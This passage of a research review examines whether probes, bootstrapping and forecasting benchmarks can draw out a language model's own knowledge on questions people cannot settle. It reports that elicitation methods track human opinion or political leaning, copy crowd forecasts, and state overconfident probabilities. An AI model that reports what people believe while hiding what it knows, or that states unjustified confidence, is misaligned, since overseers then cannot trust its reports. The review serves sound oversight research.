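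where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or not at all. If those accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%, on material from primary-school science to university courses. They think easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend much on difficulty. Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones when the hard labels contained more errors. But they warned that performance might decline if the gap in difficulty became large enough.

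Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that it did. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On other datasets, models sometimes did worse than before training when the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty.

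Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained model, while Hase and colleagues compared the improvement from training on easy questions with that from training on hard ones. If training on hard questions adds only two points, training on easy ones can recover most of that gain and still improve the model very little. The studies also differ on which questions are hard. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions people consider difficult are often not the ones models get wrong, so a question that people find easy may not be easy for the model.

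People knew the answer to every question in both studies, so neither tests whether a model will go beyond what any person knows.

### Removing the favourable conditions

Canavan and colleagues argue that most experiments have been too easy for these methods. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false claims are equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built new datasets that each lacked one of these conditions.

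| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing beyond the question |
| Prompt with random labels | Examples labelled by chance |
| Bootstrapping | Examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds |
| CCS and PCA probes | Contrast pairs without labels |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements that one number is larger than another |
| Combined probe | CCS loss on the hard questions and ordinary labelled training on the easy ones |
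| Ensemble | Up to 256 probes, each with its own weight in the final score |

The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gives similar labels with much less compute. For comparison, they also trained a probe and wrote prompts with correct labels. None of the methods let the model write out its reasoning before answering. They had to use correct answers to pick the layer for the probes and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", so the results somewhat overstate the methods' performance.

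The first test extended the experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues put Alice's opinion in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B saw two solutions to a mathematics problem and had to judge whether the first was more correct. The prompt also said that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and rewriting one in the past or future tense usually changed it by less than two.

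Agreement with a person therefore interferes with these methods much more than a superficial feature does. As with the users who claimed expertise, the model's behavior is partly excusable, since giving weight to a professor's answer can be reasonable.

That excuse doesn't apply to another dataset, in which the distracting feature was political leaning. The prompts asked whether statements collected by a fact-checking website were factually correct, but the labels from almost every method agreed more with whether a statement was left-wing than with whether it was correct. This was true even of the easy-to-hard probe, which had been trained on statements with reliable labels. When the prompt asked about political leaning instead, every method labeled the statements by political leaning.

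Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. Some probes did well on mathematics when trained only on wrong solutions. But when at least 99% of the computer commands in training were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B ranked safe commands above malicious ones with an AUROC over 0.75.

### Combining the methods

Unsupervised methods look for whatever is prominent in the hard questions, and easy labels could help to rule out the wrong features. Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. The combined probe learned from both kinds of question at once. Some of the ensembles instead gave each probe a weight that depended on its AUROC on the easy questions:

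weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5) ÷ 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Other ensembles relied on agreement between probes instead of labels, and reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest more than half the time.

These methods sometimes helped, but never reliably. On the fact-checking data, only ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness more than political leaning. The ensembles failed a similar test on news comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content but most methods still tended to detect toxicity.

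Weighting ensembles by easy questions is close to Burns's plan of finding several candidates and then choosing among them. But easy labels can't replace the confidence test, because they would give a probe for human opinion as much weight as a probe for the model's own view.

### Confidence on questions with no answer

In the remaining test, called "impossible tasks", Canavan and colleagues mixed proposed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They rewrote the political claims so that none was objectively right or wrong. These claims should therefore score between the correct and wrong solutions. They used Llama 3.1 70B.

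To measure this, they calculated the *relative confidence* of each method on mathematics:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, and P is the set for the political claims. Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The denominator is the total variance when half the items come from each set, so the measure shows how much of that total comes from differences among the mathematics solutions.

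Suppose a method gives +4 to every correct solution and −4 to every wrong one, with equal numbers of each. The variance of G is then 16 and its mean is 0. Here are three ways the same method might score the political claims, again with half the claims getting each score:

| Political scores | Var(P) | Mean of P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 8 ÷ (8 + 0.5 + 0) = 94% |
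| +4 and −4 | 16 | 0 | 8 ÷ (8 + 8 + 0) = 50% |
| +7 and +5 | 1 | 6 | 8 ÷ (8 + 0.5 + 9) = 46% |

The first method is undecided about political claims, as it should be, while the second is as confident about them as about mathematics. The third classifies every political claim as true. Its political scores are close together, so comparing the two variances alone would make it look undecided, but the last term of the formula shows that it isn't.

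Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same mean, a relative confidence of 60% means the mathematics scores have a standard deviation only about 22% larger than that of the political scores. The methods could often distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but their scores gave almost no sign that the political claims were a different kind of question.

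They failed for different reasons. CCS partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, so it gave the two sets very different scores. An ensemble of PCA probes did relatively badly on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues explain that bootstrapping did well on mathematics but labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. That looks more like a coherent point of view, similar to the ones Mahbub and colleagues drew out on purpose, than like random overconfidence.

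This is the closest published test of whether confidence in elicited answers indicates knowledge, and the result counts against using confidence this way, because these methods readily produce confident candidates where there is nothing to know. The unsupervised probes learned partly from the political claims, so training itself may have pushed those scores apart. That is a fair criticism of CCS, but the easy-to-hard probe learned only from statements about numbers and still had a relative confidence below 60%.

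A probe trained with labels did much better when the researchers taught it to give political claims a score of 0.5. So a probe can detect something like "undecided" in the activations, although it may simply have learned to recognise political writing. Canavan and colleagues admit that the two kinds of text are unrealistically easy to tell apart.

Political claims are also an imperfect substitute for hard questions, because people have strong opinions about them. Burns recommended questions on which people have no opinion, where a method would have no liberal or conservative view to reproduce. The method might be less overconfident on those questions, or it might still give confident answers based on something else.

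More importantly, the experiment uses political value claims, which have no answer, rather than hard questions whose answers people don't know, so it can detect false confidence but not hidden knowledge. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method had found the model's own view, because a representation of what people in general would say could also pass. It could yield confident predictions about school mathematics and uncertain ones about divisive political claims.

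## Records of model confidence on questions settled later

Questions that nobody could settle when researchers asked them, but that events or a proof settled afterwards, can show what political value claims can't: whether a model's confidence was justified. The design has four steps:

1. Choose a question that nobody can settle yet, and state exactly what would count as Yes.
2. Record the model's probability, either from its answer or from a probe.
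3. Record what people think at the same time.
4. Wait for the answer, then score both records.

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better. If a forecaster always gives its favoured answer a probability p and is right a fraction r of the time, its average score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

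The term (p − r)² is the penalty for stating the wrong level of confidence, and it disappears when p equals r. The other term depends only on how often the forecaster is right. Here are four invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Probability of favoured answer | How often right | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no idea | 0.5 | 50% | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Well-informed model | 0.9 | 90% | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 |
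| Model with arbitrary confidence | 0.9 | 50% | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| Informed but overconfident model | 0.9 | 70% | 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 |

All three models have a confidence of 0.8, so the confidence test can't distinguish them, but later answers can. The Brier score isn't enough by itself, as the last row shows. That model is right 70% of the time, yet it scores no better than people with no idea because it is overconfident. Counting its right answers would show that it knows something.

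A good score doesn't show whether a model is reporting its own knowledge, because a human simulator that reasons better than people could get the same score. But a model that beats the recorded human forecast must be doing more than repeating that forecast.

The two records also have to be comparable. The price in a prediction market, where people bet on events, reflects news up until the outcome is known, so the final price is an unfair standard for a model whose training data ended months earlier. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) instead uses the price on the date each model's training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model can copy human forecasts if they get into its training data or the search results it reads, which would make comparing it with the crowd circular.

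### When models see the crowd's forecast

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, follows the four steps closely. Every two weeks it gives models 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Half come from prediction platforms, and the other half are about data such as inflation rates. Only some runs include the platform's current forecast in the prompt.

Many models copy a market forecast when the prompt includes one. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. Its answers matched the market's exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

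*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, uses ForecastBench's public data to measure how much the market price helps models forecast. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, and scores them on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. So these models knew little about the future on their own, and they usually made the human forecast worse when they adjusted it.

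Copying the human forecast resembles human simulation, but it's weak evidence that a model has a better answer that it doesn't output. The forecast was in the prompt, and copying an accurate market is reasonable.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested whether copying also loses information. They had four open models forecast 4,974 questions, first from the question alone and then with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model.

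| Measure | Question alone | Outside forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outside forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average difference from it | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Models' own Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Reduction in Brier score from blending the two forecasts | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Seeing the crowd's forecast made the models slightly more accurate but halved what their own forecasts could add to it, so some of their earlier disagreement with the crowd had been informative. Tiwari and colleagues only used questions dated at least a month after the training data ended, but can't rule out that the data included some outcomes, because the questions had already been resolved.

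The models added little information to the outside forecast. The best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than that forecast, and combining all four models with the forecast improved its score by 3.35%. The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight was about 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

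*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, reports a less encouraging result. It covers about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and measures how much using a model's forecast alongside the market price improves predictions. The gain was about 0.001 nats, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by a tenth of a percent, and it did not increase between 2024 and 2026. For *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, the gain was about 0.09 nats, or 9%, although that figure comes from a single round.

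The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Tiwari and colleagues also found almost no gain on Polymarket, one of the markets in their data. Part of their overall improvement came from markets with less trading and from questions where the outside forecast came from a statistical model.

They also checked whether a model's stated confidence predicted when it would beat the outside forecast, which bears more directly on the confidence test. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than guessing, while a measure based on past performance reached 0.68. So high stated confidence was no sign that these models knew something other forecasters didn't. A probe or stronger models might do better, but neither is safe to assume.

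### Comparisons with expert forecasters

The best forecasting systems do much better than a model answering from memory. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

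In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasting, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats. Dominus added that a model can match the superforecasters without knowing more than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price in the prompt, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market price.

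In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes a newer comparison that doesn't depend on old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems and won by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points per question.

Models given only the question are still much weaker. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested them on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the more recent ones, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of Yes outcomes, would have scored about 0.216. That is a better baseline here than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because one answer was more common than the other. The models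 also tended to make large errors on the same questions, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent forecasters.

None of this directly tests a model's confidence on questions where people have no confidence, because the crowd usually has a view. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Part of this pattern, which seems promising for Burns's idea, is automatic, because a forecaster who departs from a price of 99% can gain very little and lose a lot.

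### Unsolved questions and answers people can check

Unlike many forecasting questions, an open research question is settled only when someone solves it. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted enough views and votes, and passed checks by AI models and people. Most of the 500 are about science and mathematics, but some are about history or science fiction.

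The researchers then asked several models for answers, used other models to screen them, and sent those that passed to human reviewers. Of the 91 answers people had been able to check, 10 were correct. Many of the others cited references that don't exist. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models, and the total number of correct answers was still 10. Screening had passed 88 of GPT-5's answers, and people had confirmed none of them, but much of the checking was unfinished.

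Nie and colleagues hoped that models would recognise right answers more easily than produce them. On a set of very hard exam questions, OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. That comparison overstates o3's skill as a judge, because most of the answers were wrong. In the researchers' main test of screening methods, only about 13% of answers were right, so rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate. The most selective method was 85.4% accurate. It was still useful, since 40% of the answers it accepted were right, but a model's approval can't replace a real check.

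UQ also leaves out some of the questions that would matter most for the confidence test. The researchers had one model attempt each question and another estimate the chance that the attempt was correct, then discarded questions where this estimate averaged more than 40%. This makes the collection harder but removes many questions on which models would have been confident.

Mathematics offers much firmer checks, even on questions that people have failed to answer for decades. According to the Jacobian conjecture, any set of polynomial formulas that meets a certain condition can be reversed by another set of polynomials. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had helped to discover. It was extremely hard to find, but anyone can check such a counterexample with algebra.

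*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses this difference by offering 113 mostly unsolved problems whose proposed answers a computer can test. But most open problems ask for a proof rather than a testable object, and testing proposed objects can never show that no suitable object exists.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) avoids both difficulties by requiring formal proofs. The benchmark has 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A model resolves a conjecture by proving or disproving it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 on a budget of $200 per conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also supply open problems in this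 form.

These collections come close to what the confidence test needs, since each conjecture is a clear yes-or-no question that nobody had settled, and a proof then gives the answer. But people usually propose a conjecture because they think it's true, so a model that imitates mathematicians should lean towards Yes. Disproofs would be the most informative cases, because that expectation was wrong. Also, only the conjectures that someone resolves can be scored, and those are probably the easier ones. OEIS Open scores the proofs, not any probability the model gave beforehand.

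### Confidence recorded before a proof

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's confidence before it attempted open problems. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and gave a probability of success for each. The same family of models then worked on all of them until September 1. The researchers removed problems that had already been solved or were not clearly stated, which left 87.

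| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated chance of solving a problem was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate and gave it for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

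The model's confidence still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. That figure is based on only nine solved problems, and the model used the same method for several of them. Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions in Lean, although some proofs assume facts from geometry that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

The confidence test needs a different probability from the one they recorded. A model might think a conjecture is 95% likely to be true but give itself only a 5% chance of proving it. *CALIBER* (2026) draws a related distinction for models that reason at length before answering. Before reasoning, the model's confidence is about whether it will solve the problem, and afterwards it is about whether its answer is right. For Burns's purpose, researchers would have to ask the model for the probability that the conjecture is true, or read it with a probe, before anyone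 had a proof. Even then, a probability near 0.5 could be accurate, since a model that later finds a proof may not have known the answer when it first read the question.

No published study appears to record a model's probability that an open conjecture is true and score it after a proof, or to apply the confidence test itself to questions settled later. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* comes close by scoring a forecasting probe against real outcomes, but the probe evaluates only the model's own forecasts and has no competing feature that represents human opinion.

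### Consistency checks while the answer is unknown

Researchers can find some of a model's mistakes before a question is settled. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, which is possible even when nobody knows the right answer to any of them. The paper applies this test to chess positions and forecasts, among other tasks, and finds inconsistencies in each area.

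Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a law will pass by June and a 70% chance that it will pass by December. A law that passes by June has also passed by December, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. Whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the model's numbers must be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

Passing a consistency check is much less informative than failing one, as with coherence checks on probes. These checks can reject a bad candidate early, but they can't show that a confident candidate is right.

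### How training changes a model's confidence

The reliability of a recorded probability also depends on the model's training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only pre-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. This makes sense because the pre-training loss, like the Brier score, is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often things happen.

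Later training can undo this calibration. The same paper compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The original and a version trained on example answers were reasonably well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences was significantly worse. Models also became poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step, even if they had only been pre-trained. This is a problem for the confidence test, since many hard questions require long reasoning.

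Newer models also get extensive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already badly overconfident in mathematics before this training, with an average gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, and that the training made them more overconfident. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't reward expressing doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies the same problem in benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. It also cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

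One remedy is to make calibration part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier penalty. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence p, its average reward is

0.6 − [(p − 0.6)² + 0.24]

which is highest when p is 0.6. Models trained this way were better calibrated, including on kinds of problem that weren't in the training.

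This training still needs questions with known answers, so one can only hope that the improvement carries over to questions beyond human competence. The improvement would have to be large, since the probabilities that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave for the 87 conjectures add up to about 54 expected solutions, and it found nine.
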